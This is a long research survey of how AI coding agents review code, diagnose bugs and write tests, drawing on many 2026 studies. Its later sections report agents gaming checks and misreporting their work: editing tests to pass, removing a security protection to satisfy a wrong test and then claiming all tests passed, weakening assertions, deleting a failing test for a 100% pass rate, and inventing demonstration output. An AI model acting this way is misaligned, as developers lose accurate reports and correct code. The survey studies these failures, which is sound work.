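An audit has no version of the code in which a particular bug is known to be absent. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a version for each of 265 real changes that had introduced or left behind a security flaw in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each fixed version combines the original change with its later repair. An agent reviewed either the flawed or the fixed version, with access to the rest of the code but without being told about the flaw.

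A judge model gave credit only if a finding explained the actual cause of the flaw. On the vulnerable versions, the eight models found between 32.5% (MiniMax M3) and 78.1% (Grok 4.6) of the flaws.

The judge never credited an agent with finding the flaw in the fixed versions, but Yang and colleagues point out that this does not show a false alarm rate of zero. The judge credits a finding only if it describes the flaw and the flaw is in the code. After the repair the flaw is gone, so the judge should reject the agent's old finding even if the agent repeats it word for word. To count false alarms, the judge would have to check only whether the finding describes the removed flaw as still present.

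The agents still reported at least one finding on most of the fixed versions, from 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.4% for GLM 5.3. These percentages aren't false alarm rates, because some of the findings may describe other real bugs and nobody checked them all.

Some evidence suggests that a correct diagnosis helped agents recognise the repair. When an agent's only finding on the vulnerable version was correct, it reported nothing on the fixed version 44.0% of the time, compared with 16.0% when that finding was wrong. The same pattern could arise if some changes were easier to assess than others.

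The misses are more informative about diagnosis. The eight models had 779 misses in total, and in 68% of them the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. In one change to the download tool curl, part of a request pointed to memory that the program would free along with the connection. All eight agents reported something in the right file, but four said that the program failed to free the memory. An agent that acted on that diagnosis might add code to free it, which would be a wrong-cause fix and could make things worse.

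Yang and colleagues did not recheck all the rejected findings by hand, so some of them may describe a second real bug. Even so, a finding's location is a poor measure of whether the agent diagnosed the flaw correctly. If any finding in the right file counted as a detection, agents would have been credited with detecting the flaw in 74.9% of the fixed versions, where it no longer existed.

Whether a reviewer blocks a change is also a poor measure. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) compares the review systems PRGuard and CodeRabbit on 12 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities. Both systems blocked the same number of changes, but PRGuard named the actual vulnerability in 2.5 times as many of them.

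### Requiring a test that shows the bug

A reviewer could instead accept a finding only if it comes with a test that makes the bug happen. *WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) inserted 1,300 bugs into six Java projects, each in code that an existing test ran. The researchers kept a bug only if that test exposed it, and removed the test before the agent started. The agent received the bug's type and location and had up to three attempts to write its own test.

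Codex with GPT-5.4 did best of six combinations of agent and model, succeeding on 68.9% of a sample of 900 cases, while the worst succeeded on 18.2%. Giving Codex a list of the functions that ran leading up to the bug raised its success rate only from 67.1% to 70.7%. For one type of bug, its success rate fell from 80% when few functions were involved to 52% when many were.

Every bug in WitnessGym is real, including the 31.1% that Codex failed to expose. A project that discarded every report without a working test would lose nearly a third of these bugs, even if it used Codex, the best agent, and told it where each bug was. WitnessGym contains no false reports, so it can't be used to measure how many of those the same rule would remove.

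In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied both true and false bug reports and found that ordinary coding agents are biased towards success. When asked to demonstrate a bug, these agents sometimes produce a script that doesn't show it, or even invent the output. AnyPoC therefore uses one agent to check the facts in the report, another to write and run the demonstration, and a third to rerun it independently.

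AnyPoC produced 37% more valid demonstrations of real bugs than agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and rejected 9.7 times as many false reports. One report claimed that copying zero bytes from a null pointer broke the rules of the programming language Rust. The checking agent compared two versions of the language's documentation, saw that the rule had changed, and rejected the report. From more than 2,000 reports, AnyPoC identified 121 new bugs, and developers have confirmed 108 of them.

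Zhao and colleagues accept a valid demonstration as proof of a bug, but they don't treat the lack of one as proof that the bug doesn't exist. It makes sense to record each finding as demonstrated, refuted or undecided. A failing test proves a bug only if the behavior it checks for is correct.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What researchers know in advance | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|
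| Judging a short program | Whether the program is correct | How often a model rejects correct code |
| Auditing a repository | Which bugs maintainers later fixed | How many of those bugs an agent finds; imagined bugs only if someone checks the other findings |
| Reviewing a change and its fixed companion | That one flaw is present or gone | Whether an agent explains that flaw correctly; false claims about it only with a separate question |
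| Writing a test for a reported bug | That the bug is real | How many real bugs an agent can demonstrate |

Rates from different designs can't be compared directly. GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of the correct modules in Mahmud's study, but the panel rejected 5% of GPT-5.4's findings in PROBE. Mahmud's model had to judge every module and couldn't run anything, while the agent in PROBE could run code and choose what to report. The percentages also have different denominators, correct modules in Mahmud's study and reported findings in PROBE.

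To convert one into the other, we need to know how common bugs are. Let *b* be the share of modules with a bug, *f* the share of correct modules that a reviewer rejects, and *m* the share of buggy modules that it misses. The share of its rejections that are false is then

*f* × (1 − *b*) / [*f* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*) × *b*]

Half of the modules in Mahmud's benchmark are buggy. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 modules in a real project are buggy, and that the reviewers' error rates stay the same. GPT-5.4 would correctly reject about 19 buggy modules and wrongly reject about 283 correct ones, so 94% of its rejections would be false. Claude Haiku 5.5 is one of the two most accurate reviewers in the benchmark, but 48% of its rejections would still be false.

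In all of these experiments, researchers told the model to look for faults or judge whether they exist, which may encourage it to find some. Agents that are only writing code seem to have the opposite problem of missing real bugs. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, gave 11 models programming tasks in which the original developers had introduced a bug that someone later fixed. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without introducing the bug. When Patel and colleagues told them about the bug, the average success rate was 91.2%.

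## Experiments on wrong diagnoses of real faults

An agent can also misdiagnose a real bug. A failed patch doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong, because people and agents also write bad patches for bugs they understand. Researchers have tried to isolate the diagnosis in three ways. They give the agent a false explanation and see whether it acts on it, correct a false belief the agent already holds and see whether the patch improves, or build a system with a known fault and ask the agent to name it.

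### Planting a wrong explanation

Bug reports often include the reporter's theory of the cause. In one report, a function that should average scores over selected labels gave wrong results, and the reporter thought this happened whenever the selection included label 0. In fact the function ignored the selection and averaged over every label. An agent accepted the reporter's theory and added a special case for label 0, which left the real fault in place.

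Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, found this case in published agent traces and built an experiment around the same pattern:

1. They chose tasks from SWE-bench Verified that at least three of five models had already solved.
2. The model o4-mini saw the correct patch and wrote a plausible but wrong diagnosis of two or three sentences, which the researchers added to the issue.
3. An agent running GPT-4.1 worked on the altered issue. The researchers cut its trace at the point where it had gathered the relevant information and was ready to act.
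4. Each model under test received this unfinished trace and wrote the next step.

A judge model sorted these steps into three groups. A misled agent accepts the false diagnosis and acts on it. A partly influenced agent might inspect the function blamed in the false diagnosis without endorsing the diagnosis. A resistant agent follows the evidence instead. In one resistant case, involving a data mask, the agent read the code that sets the mask, saw that it simply stores the value it receives, and then looked at how the object is created.

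| Model | Misled | Partly influenced | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 38% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 23% | 28% |

Zhang and colleagues report the misled rate and an average score. The other two columns follow from those figures if a partly influenced step scores half a point. DeepSeek's reasoning model had the lowest misled rate, 5.3%, but its evaluation was incomplete because some of the traces were too long for it.

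The judge agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time across the whole benchmark, so small differences between models mean little. The experiment also stops after one step, so it counts an agent as misled even if the agent would have corrected its mistake after a failed test.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, let the agents finish and scored their final patches. It used newer models and ran the tasks with and without bad advice. A model that had seen the correct patch wrote the advice, which confidently pointed to a wrong file, a wrong change or a wrong cause, in words such as "I think the issue is in...". The table shows the percentage of tasks each model resolved.

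| Model | SWE-bench Verified, normal | With bad advice | SWE-bench Pro, normal | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 57.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 | 70.8 | 53.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 | 68.8 | 53.8 | 37.2 |

Bad advice lowered the score in nine of the ten comparisons. Opus 4.8 started with the highest score on SWE-bench Verified and lost 14.5 percentage points, about twice as many as the Gemini models lost. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily harder to mislead.

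Warning the agents in general terms that users can be wrong hardly helped on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10.9% of its normal score without the warning and 11.1% with it. When the warning included the exact false suggestion, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash returned to roughly their normal scores, which confirms that the suggestion had caused their losses. Gemini 3.7 Flash still lost 7.9%, so something else may explain most of its drop. On this benchmark the researchers had replaced the reporter's own ideas in each issue with the false one, and some of the ideas they removed may have been useful.

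An agent that can run tests can fix a bug even after receiving a wrong suggestion. In one variant, Wu and colleagues instructed agents to always follow the bad advice, and the agents still resolved between 50.2% and 60.6% of the tasks by testing their work and correcting it.

A judge model also looked for the point in each trace where the agent gave in or objected. In failed runs, agents typically gave in early. In 53.5% to 89.3% of these cases, depending on the model, they accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. They voiced doubt and then complied much less often, in 19.0% of cases for Opus 4.8 and under 11% for the other models. Some agents also restated the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis. An agent that sticks to a user's idea may be deferring to the user, so anyone who reads a trace for confirmation bias needs to check where the hypothesis came from.

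### Correcting a false belief

Experiments with planted explanations show that a false belief can make a repair fail, but they don't measure how often agents form such beliefs unprompted. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for these unprompted beliefs in 400 traces from SWE-bench Pro, produced by running four models in the same simple harness on the same 100 tasks. All four models have open weights, which matters because the full reasoning of commercial models is usually hidden.

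| Model | Released | Tasks resolved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 64 |

GPT-5.6 Luna split the agents' reasoning into 76,537 checkable claims, about 191 per trace, such as what a function returns or what the task requires. An agent running the same model then compared each claim with the original code and the documentation, without seeing the patch or the test results, and refuted 11.2%. Two of the researchers rechecked 896 of these refutations and agreed with 86.3%, which puts the share of false claims at 9.6% or more. The true share is probably higher, because nobody searched for false claims that the checking agent had missed.

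Agents seldom invented functions or files. Of the claims that the researchers confirmed were false, only 11.3% referred to something that didn't exist or was the wrong thing, while 53.3% named the right thing but misdescribed what it does. Agents were more reliable about what the task required (5.5% of claims refuted) than about how the existing code behaved (13.5%) or whether a proposed fix would work (14.7%).

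The number of false claims in a run is a poor guide to whether its patch is right. Of the 212 successful runs, 96.7% contained at least one false claim, and the two runs with the most, 128 each, both succeeded. Often the patch didn't depend on the claim, or the agent found its mistake in time. In one run, Qwen3.8 assumed that a version-number class treats 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then ran a check that failed and corrected itself. Qwen3.8 resolved more tasks than Qwen3.6 but made 2.3 times as many false claims, mainly because it reasoned at greater length and more often about the existing code.

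To find the false claims that mattered, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the 188 failed runs:

1. A researcher wrote the further changes that the failed patch needed to pass all the tests and meet the requirements.
2. The researcher read the agent's whole reasoning and looked for false claims that could explain a defect in the patch, then marked which of the further changes would repair that defect.
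3. The researchers replayed the run up to the moment before submission, sent the agent a message correcting one claim, and asked it to revise its patch and submit again.
4. They checked whether the revision repaired the linked defect, and ran the tests.

The researchers corrected the claim at the end of the run, although the agent had usually made it much earlier. Restarting from the earlier step could have led to a completely different patch, leaving them unable to tell what the correction had changed.

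The second step linked 127 of the 188 incorrect patches (67.6%) to at least one false claim. It linked 182 false claims in total, only about one in 26 of those in the failed runs. The researchers replayed each linked claim separately.

| Result of correcting one claim | Replays, of 182 |
|---|---|
| Agent repaired the linked defect | 162 (89.0%) |
| Patch passed more tests than before | 34 (18.7%) |
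| Patch resolved the whole task | 21 (11.5%) |

The repairs were small, with a median of 13 changed lines compared with 101 in the original patches. Many had no effect on the test results because the tests never exercised the repaired behaviour. In one task, the agent had to reserve certain tags on a web forum for privileged users. On whether to compare tags by exact spelling, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote, "Probably exact." But the forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". Correcting the claim closed this security hole but did not change any test result.

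Other patches still failed because they had further defects. In runs with a linked false claim, the repairs tied to those claims made up, on average, only 40.1% of the lines the patch still needed. Correcting all the linked claims in a run together resolved 22 of the 188 failed tasks, which would raise the average success rate from 53.0% to 58.5%.

Wang and colleagues take the 89.0% as confirmation that the false claims caused the defects. The replay is good evidence that agents can use a correction, but weaker evidence about what caused the original mistake. A message that corrects a claim also directs the agent to the faulty code, much like a precise bug report, so the agent might have repaired the defect even if it had arisen in some other way. A useful control would be a message that points to the same code without correcting the claim. The researchers also knew the defects when they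 chose the claims, and the two people who identified the claims judged whether the repairs matched.

The 67.6% figure is also not the rate of wrong-cause fixes. Some of these tasks ask for new features, so there is no bug to diagnose. Of the 182 linked claims, 69 concerned how the existing code behaves, 61 what the task requires and 50 how the fix would work. Only two concerned where the existing code falls short, the category closest to a diagnosis. An agent can also misdiagnose a bug by misreading the code around it, so the true number of misdiagnoses could be well above two, but we can't determine it from the published categories.

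The researchers found no false claim behind the defects in the remaining 61 failed runs. Some of those agents reasoned correctly but made a mistake while editing. One wrote a new file by hand in patch format and gave the wrong line count, which cut the file short and broke the build.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) sorted 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents by root cause and also found that false premises were the main problem. Once an agent had adopted a false premise, its later reasoning could be consistent and still lead it further from the solution.

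### Repair without diagnosis

With real software, researchers have to reconstruct the true cause afterwards, and they can't know the result of every test the agent didn't run. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using simulated gene networks. Each network has 20 genes that switch one another up or down, three outside signals and three measurable traits. The researchers introduce one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is always on. The fault pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range.

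The agent can't see the wiring. It has 31 experiments, in which it can raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals and read the traits. It must then name the faulty part and say what is wrong with it. It can propose a treatment only after submitting this diagnosis, so it can't try treatments until one works and then invent a diagnosis to match.

The table shows average scores on 20 networks of medium difficulty. A diagnosis earns half credit if it names the right part but the wrong kind of fault.

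| Agent | Diagnosis | Restored to health |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |

With only 20 networks, the margins of error are wide, about 24 points either way for Opus 4.6's diagnoses. But every model did better at treatment than at diagnosis. A treatment can leave a fault in place and compensate for it by acting on a gene further down the chain, much as the shortened loop compensated for the fault in Zeller's sorting program. A program with no language model (last row) restored more networks than three of the seven models did, so this takes little understanding.

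Gogleva and colleagues then looked for the reason in 420 sessions on 60 networks. Agents that ran more experiments than usual for their model did no better. Their diagnoses were correct 26% of the time, compared with 29% for agents that ran fewer. In 53 of the 60 networks, the permitted experiments were enough to identify the fault.

The researchers next checked whether the agents chose uninformative experiments. They called an experiment discriminating if its result would differ between the true fault and another fault that also fitted the starting symptoms. Of the agents' 6,596 experiments on networks where such experiments existed, 24.1% were discriminating, compared with 19.2% if the agents had chosen at random.

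This is the most direct measurement so far of how often agents run discriminating tests, but it is an imperfect way to judge an agent's reasoning. It compares the true fault with its rivals, regardless of what the agent believed at the time. An agent that separated two wrong hypotheses might get no credit, while one that ran a useful experiment by accident would get full credit. The budget also encourages agents to try each gene once before doing anything else. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 tried every gene in every session, which left them only a few experiments for following up an idea. Such a sweep would probably give a result close to chance.

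The sweep did turn up evidence. In 91% of the relevant sessions, the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before its diagnosis, typically with 16 more experiments still to come. Yet only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. In one session, an agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways, but all the results fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments, blamed G008 anyway, and then restored the network to health.

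Agents that pushed the faulty part both up and down were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that pushed it in only one direction. Testing both ways may make the cause easier to see, but an agent that already suspects the right part also has more reason to test it thoroughly. This comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### Working out what each hypothesis predicts

Gogleva and colleagues wanted to find out why agents failed to use good evidence, so they asked all seven models questions about logs from 43 sessions, nearly all run by Opus 4.6. They started with easy questions and gradually removed the help they gave the models.

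| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One result, two possible causes, and what each cause predicts | 97–100% |
| The full log, two possible causes, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The full log and two possible causes | 51–74% |
| The full log only | 37–77% |
| No log: the model's own live session on the same networks | 9–58% |

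In a further test, each model received a working hypothesis and a single result, and had to keep or revise the hypothesis. Six of the seven models did this almost perfectly. DeepSeek V3 revised too readily, keeping the hypothesis only 74% of the time when the evidence supported it. So most of these models would give up a hypothesis when shown a conflicting result on its own, and they could also find the decisive result in a log of about 22 experiments.

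Every model became less accurate when the researchers took away the predictions and it had to work out for itself what each fault would do to the traits. Gogleva and colleagues attribute the failure to this step. That would explain why the agent blamed G008. It had the results, but if it never worked out what a fault in G008 should have produced, it had nothing to compare them with. It would also explain why agents were correct about as often on networks where only one fault fitted the symptoms from the start (31%) as on networks where an experiment was needed to rule out other faults (30%).

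This explanation is uncertain for two reasons. First, the models had only 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, for each answer about a full log, which is very little room for tracing a fault through a network of 20 genes. With more room they might have made better predictions. Second, in the last two log questions, choosing between two causes should be much easier than naming one of 43 possible faults, yet the best score was slightly higher on the harder question. The models probably had some way to spot the fault without predicting each cause's effects.

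The models also treated noise as evidence. When both causes predicted practically the same result, the correct answer was that the experiment could not tell them apart, but the models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the cause whose prediction was numerically closer to the result.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to code. Gogleva and colleagues do not claim that their failure rates carry over even to real biology. The agents in their study had to infer invisible wiring from a few readings, whereas a coding agent can read the program. It can find out what a hypothesis predicts by following the relevant lines or by making the change and running the code. Code is harder in other ways, because the agent has no list of 43 possible faults to choose from and a bug can involve several places at once. All seven models are also older than the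 current leading ones.

### Diagnosis in large systems

Failures in distributed systems, in which many machines work together, are often hard to reproduce. A coding agent may therefore have to reason from logs and source code alone, which puts it in a position closer to that of the agents in the gene study. For *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real bugs from 11 such systems and asked agents to point to the faulty code without fixing it. Three people independently marked the lines responsible for each bug, then agreed on a final answer.

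GPT-6 Astra found the most faulty blocks of code, 72.6%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 71.8%. Both found the right file about 85% of the time. Among reports with no usable stack trace (a list of the functions running when the program failed), GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the faulty blocks if the report named the faulty function and 65.6% if it named no relevant code. A report can mislead agents without containing a false diagnosis. One report described a problem with how servers in a cluster reach agreement, and agents went straight to the directory for that feature, but the fault was in a file one level above it.

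In a pilot on six bugs, the researchers passed diagnoses to a second agent that attempted the repair. That agent edited the faulty block in 50.0% of attempts when it had a good diagnosis, 11.1% when it had none and 0% when it had a poor one. Six bugs are far too few to show that a poor diagnosis is worse than none. However, the experiment directly measures how much a diagnosis contributes to a repair, and it would be easy to repeat with more bugs.

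Jiang and colleagues also argue that agents get stuck on their first idea. Agents ended up blaming files that were not among the first two they had opened in only 26 of 124 runs (21.0%). The researchers call this late recovery, but it happened in only 9 of the 80 successful runs, compared with 17 of the 44 unsuccessful ones (39%), where the agent moved on from its first files and was still wrong. Successful agents had mostly opened the right file early and had no reason to leave it. A low rate of late changes is therefore poor evidence that agents get stuck unless we also know whether their first idea was correct. Most of the runs used a harness that the researchers tested only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models.

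### Patches at the wrong level

In ordinary repair benchmarks, an agent that misdiagnoses a bug often patches roughly the right place but treats a symptom. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All 19 agents failed the same 55 tasks, and 12 of those looked easy because a correct fix changed at most ten lines in a single file. For each of the 12, the paper compared the patch from one of the best agents with the developers' own.

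The agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10, so it rarely failed because of poor searching. In 10 of the 12 tasks, the researchers concluded that the agent had changed the code at the wrong level or misjudged how broad the fix should be. In one of the other two, the agent abandoned a correct fix, and in the other it lacked specialist knowledge of the typesetting system TeX.

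One of the ten involves Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting to keep it sharp. When a user saved a figure to a file, the library stored the doubled value, and loading the file doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers added three lines that save the original value. The agent understood that the setting was doubling but misdiagnosed the cause. It tried to stop the doubling itself and edited four files that handle display.

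Jin and Chen found the same gap when models reviewed short programs. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o correctly described how a buggy program would misbehave in 98.2% of cases but identified the type of bug in only 59.1%.

The ten tasks show that symptom-level patches occur, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected tasks that every agent had failed. Flaws in the benchmark may also explain some of the failures. On the 12 tasks, a fix had to make about twice as many failing tests pass as on similar tasks that every agent solved, and OpenAI's engineers found serious flaws in more than half of the hard tasks they reviewed from the same benchmark. A patch at a different level from the developers' patch can be correct, and a narrow test could reject it. The agents date from February 2026 or earlier.

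In one of the ten, Mehtiyev and Assunção's label for the failure suggests that the agent adopted a fix proposed in the issue when the code needed a redesign. If so, the case is a natural example of what the planted explanations imitate.

An agent can reproduce a bug and still misdiagnose it. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes a SymPy bug in which dividing polynomials gave a wrong answer. An agent called Prometheus reproduced the error, blamed the way the code handled symbols, and didn't reconsider that diagnosis over several rounds of reasoning. Its patch produced the output it expected on its own test cases but failed the benchmark's test of the division function.

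## Studies of agents that change tests or rely on tests they wrote

An agent can end a run with passing tests even if its diagnosis is wrong. It may change an existing test's expected result to match what its code does, or it may write a new test based on the same misunderstanding as its patch, as Prometheus apparently did.

In many projects no other test would catch the error. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none of the changed lines. In those pull requests, the agent's own test is the only automatic check, if the agent wrote one. The presence of a test file is weak evidence of its quality, since *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found that agents write the structure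 of a test far more reliably than they write a check for the right result.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents make a wrong test pass. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests in two ways:

- In the one-off version, one expected value is wrong. A problem asks how many integers from 10 to 20 are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. The answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test demands 3.
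- In the conflicting version, a second check contradicts the first, so no ordinary program can pass both.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but the prompt told them not to change any, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. The right outcome was a failing test with an explanation, so Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Newer models have replaced all those tested, but the problem persists. *SPECGUARD* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench tasks altered in the same style. The two experiments may have used different prompts, so the higher rate doesn't show that models have become worse.

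Prompts can greatly affect how often agents cheat. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest prompt. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents stop and flag the task for a person worked better there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In FixedBench, agents also left working code alone more often when the prompt allowed it.

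The cheating rate combines two kinds of pass, so it doesn't measure how often a model's diagnosis is wrong. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also often wrote code that treated the tested case specially. Such code makes the program behave wrongly, whereas editing the test may keep its behaviour correct. For example, one altered test required an object and its copy to refer to different classes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the check and explained in a comment why the classes had to be the same. Its diagnosis and the new expectation were both right, although it disobeyed the instruction.

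Biyani and Dvijotham found that 51 of the 349 altered tests concerned behaviour the issue never specifies, so they don't contradict it. One issue was about stacking matrices, but the altered test changed an entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. An agent could work out that 8 is wrong, but not from the issue.

In one of Biyani and Dvijotham's examples, an agent removed a security protection to satisfy a wrong test, even though the task had asked it to preserve that protection. It then reported that all tests passed.

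### Weakened and deleted tests

Researchers planted the contradictions in those experiments, but *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a system that changed tests without planted contradictions. In this system, several language-model agents wrote tests for the user interface of a large web application and repaired the ones that failed. Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports from 126 days, covering ten groups of test scenarios.

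Seven of the ten groups ended with every remaining test passing. In one of the seven, the system had replaced a check that a value equals 5 with an easier check that accepts almost any value except zero or an empty value. This is called assertion weakening. In another, the system repeatedly failed to repair one of two tests and deleted it on the seventh retry, after which the final report showed a 100% pass rate. Counting these two groups as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%.

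The system could change only the tests, so it had no legitimate way to make them pass if the application was at fault. Lee doesn't establish whether the application or the original test was wrong in either case, and argues that the agents had no reliable record of the intended behaviour to help them decide. The study covers one application and an unnamed model, and one person classified the results. It shows that agents weaken and delete tests in ordinary work, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

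Weakened assertions and missing tests are easy to detect by comparing the tests before and after a repair. Lee recommends sending any such change to a person for approval.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably an agent's own passing tests indicate correct code. They gave ten coding agents 73 tasks, each to build one software feature in two to ten stages. The agent gets the specification for one stage at a time and builds on its own code from earlier stages. After each stage, hidden tests check the new behaviour, but the agent never learns the result. Because the agent is building new features, a failure usually reflects faulty code or a misread requirement, not a misdiagnosed bug.

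Agents ended 73.8% of stages on a passing run of their own tests. The table compares those stages with all stages.

| Stages | Met the hidden requirements, all stages | Met them, stages that ended on a passing self-written test |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a stage that passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a stage that failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

Most of the drop to 24.5% occurs because the agent is building on faulty code, not because self-written tests become much less reliable after a failure. Its chance of success is already down to 22.6% before its test results are taken into account. In every row, knowing that the agent's tests passed raises the chance of success by only one or two percentage points.

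These figures imply that agents' own tests passed in about 77% of the stages that met the hidden requirements and about 70% of those that didn't. By Bayes' rule, a passing run multiplies the odds of success by only 1.1, about the same as reloading the page in the online shop example. The pattern was similar for the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which met the hidden requirements in 68.6% of stages that ended on a passing self-written test and 68.1% of those that ended on a failing one.

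More thorough tests help somewhat. When an agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification, 54.9% of stages met the hidden requirements, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. But an agent can test the right criterion and still check for the wrong result. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent started from sound code, tested every criterion and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures.

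One of the researchers then checked 60 such stages to see whether the hidden tests were unfair. In 34, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. In 12, that expectation followed from the specification, and in 14, it followed from the code the agent started with. The agents had the information they needed, but neither their code nor their tests reflected it.

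Agents also ended 367 stages on a failing test of their own. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. The agent had first run the same test on the stage's starting code, to see whether it already failed there, in only 23 of those 321 stages (7.2%). A measurement protocol could count how often agents do this check. Some of the other 298 explanations may still have been right, since 45.2% of stages that ended on a failing test met the hidden requirements.

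If a test already fails on a stage's starting code, the agent may still have caused the failure, because from the second stage onwards that code includes the agent's earlier work. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

### How code and tests drift into agreement

When a test fails, an agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests, then write the code, and then revise either one for up to ten rounds. They tested this with GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-30B on 455 functions missing from eight Python projects.

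Only 3.0% to 8.1% of failures, depending on the model, came from agents breaking correct code to satisfy a bad test or dropping a good test to keep bad code. In most failures, the finished code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's tests. Some of the agent's tests were correct but too weak to expose the fault, and others would have rejected even a correct implementation.

Yu and colleagues describe code and tests evolving together until they are consistent but incomplete. The agent revises them when they disagree. Once they agree, no failing test prompts it to recheck the requirement, even if both are based on the same mistake.

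Stopping an agent from changing its tests also stops it from correcting mistakes in them. When Yu and colleagues froze the tests after the first draft, all three models did worse than when they could revise both the tests and the code. The tests also became better at accepting the correct implementation and catching deliberately inserted faults when the models could revise them.

### Tests written by a separate agent

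Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, gave the two jobs to separate agents:

1. A test agent reads the issue and the faulty code and writes a test, without seeing any attempted repair.
2. The harness accepts the test only if it fails on the faulty code, and then freezes it.
3. A repair agent writes a patch and revises it up to five times in response to the test's output. It can't edit the test.
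4. The run ends when the patch passes the frozen test, when the agent decides to submit anyway, or when the revisions run out. The benchmark's own tests then score the patch.

Whether this helped depended on who wrote the tests. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified for a repair agent running Qwen-3.5-35B. A valid test fails on the original code and passes on the developers' fix.

| Source of the tests | Issues for which it wrote a valid test | Tasks resolved by the untrained repair agent | Tasks resolved by the trained repair agent |
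|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| The same Qwen model, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| The Qwen model trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |

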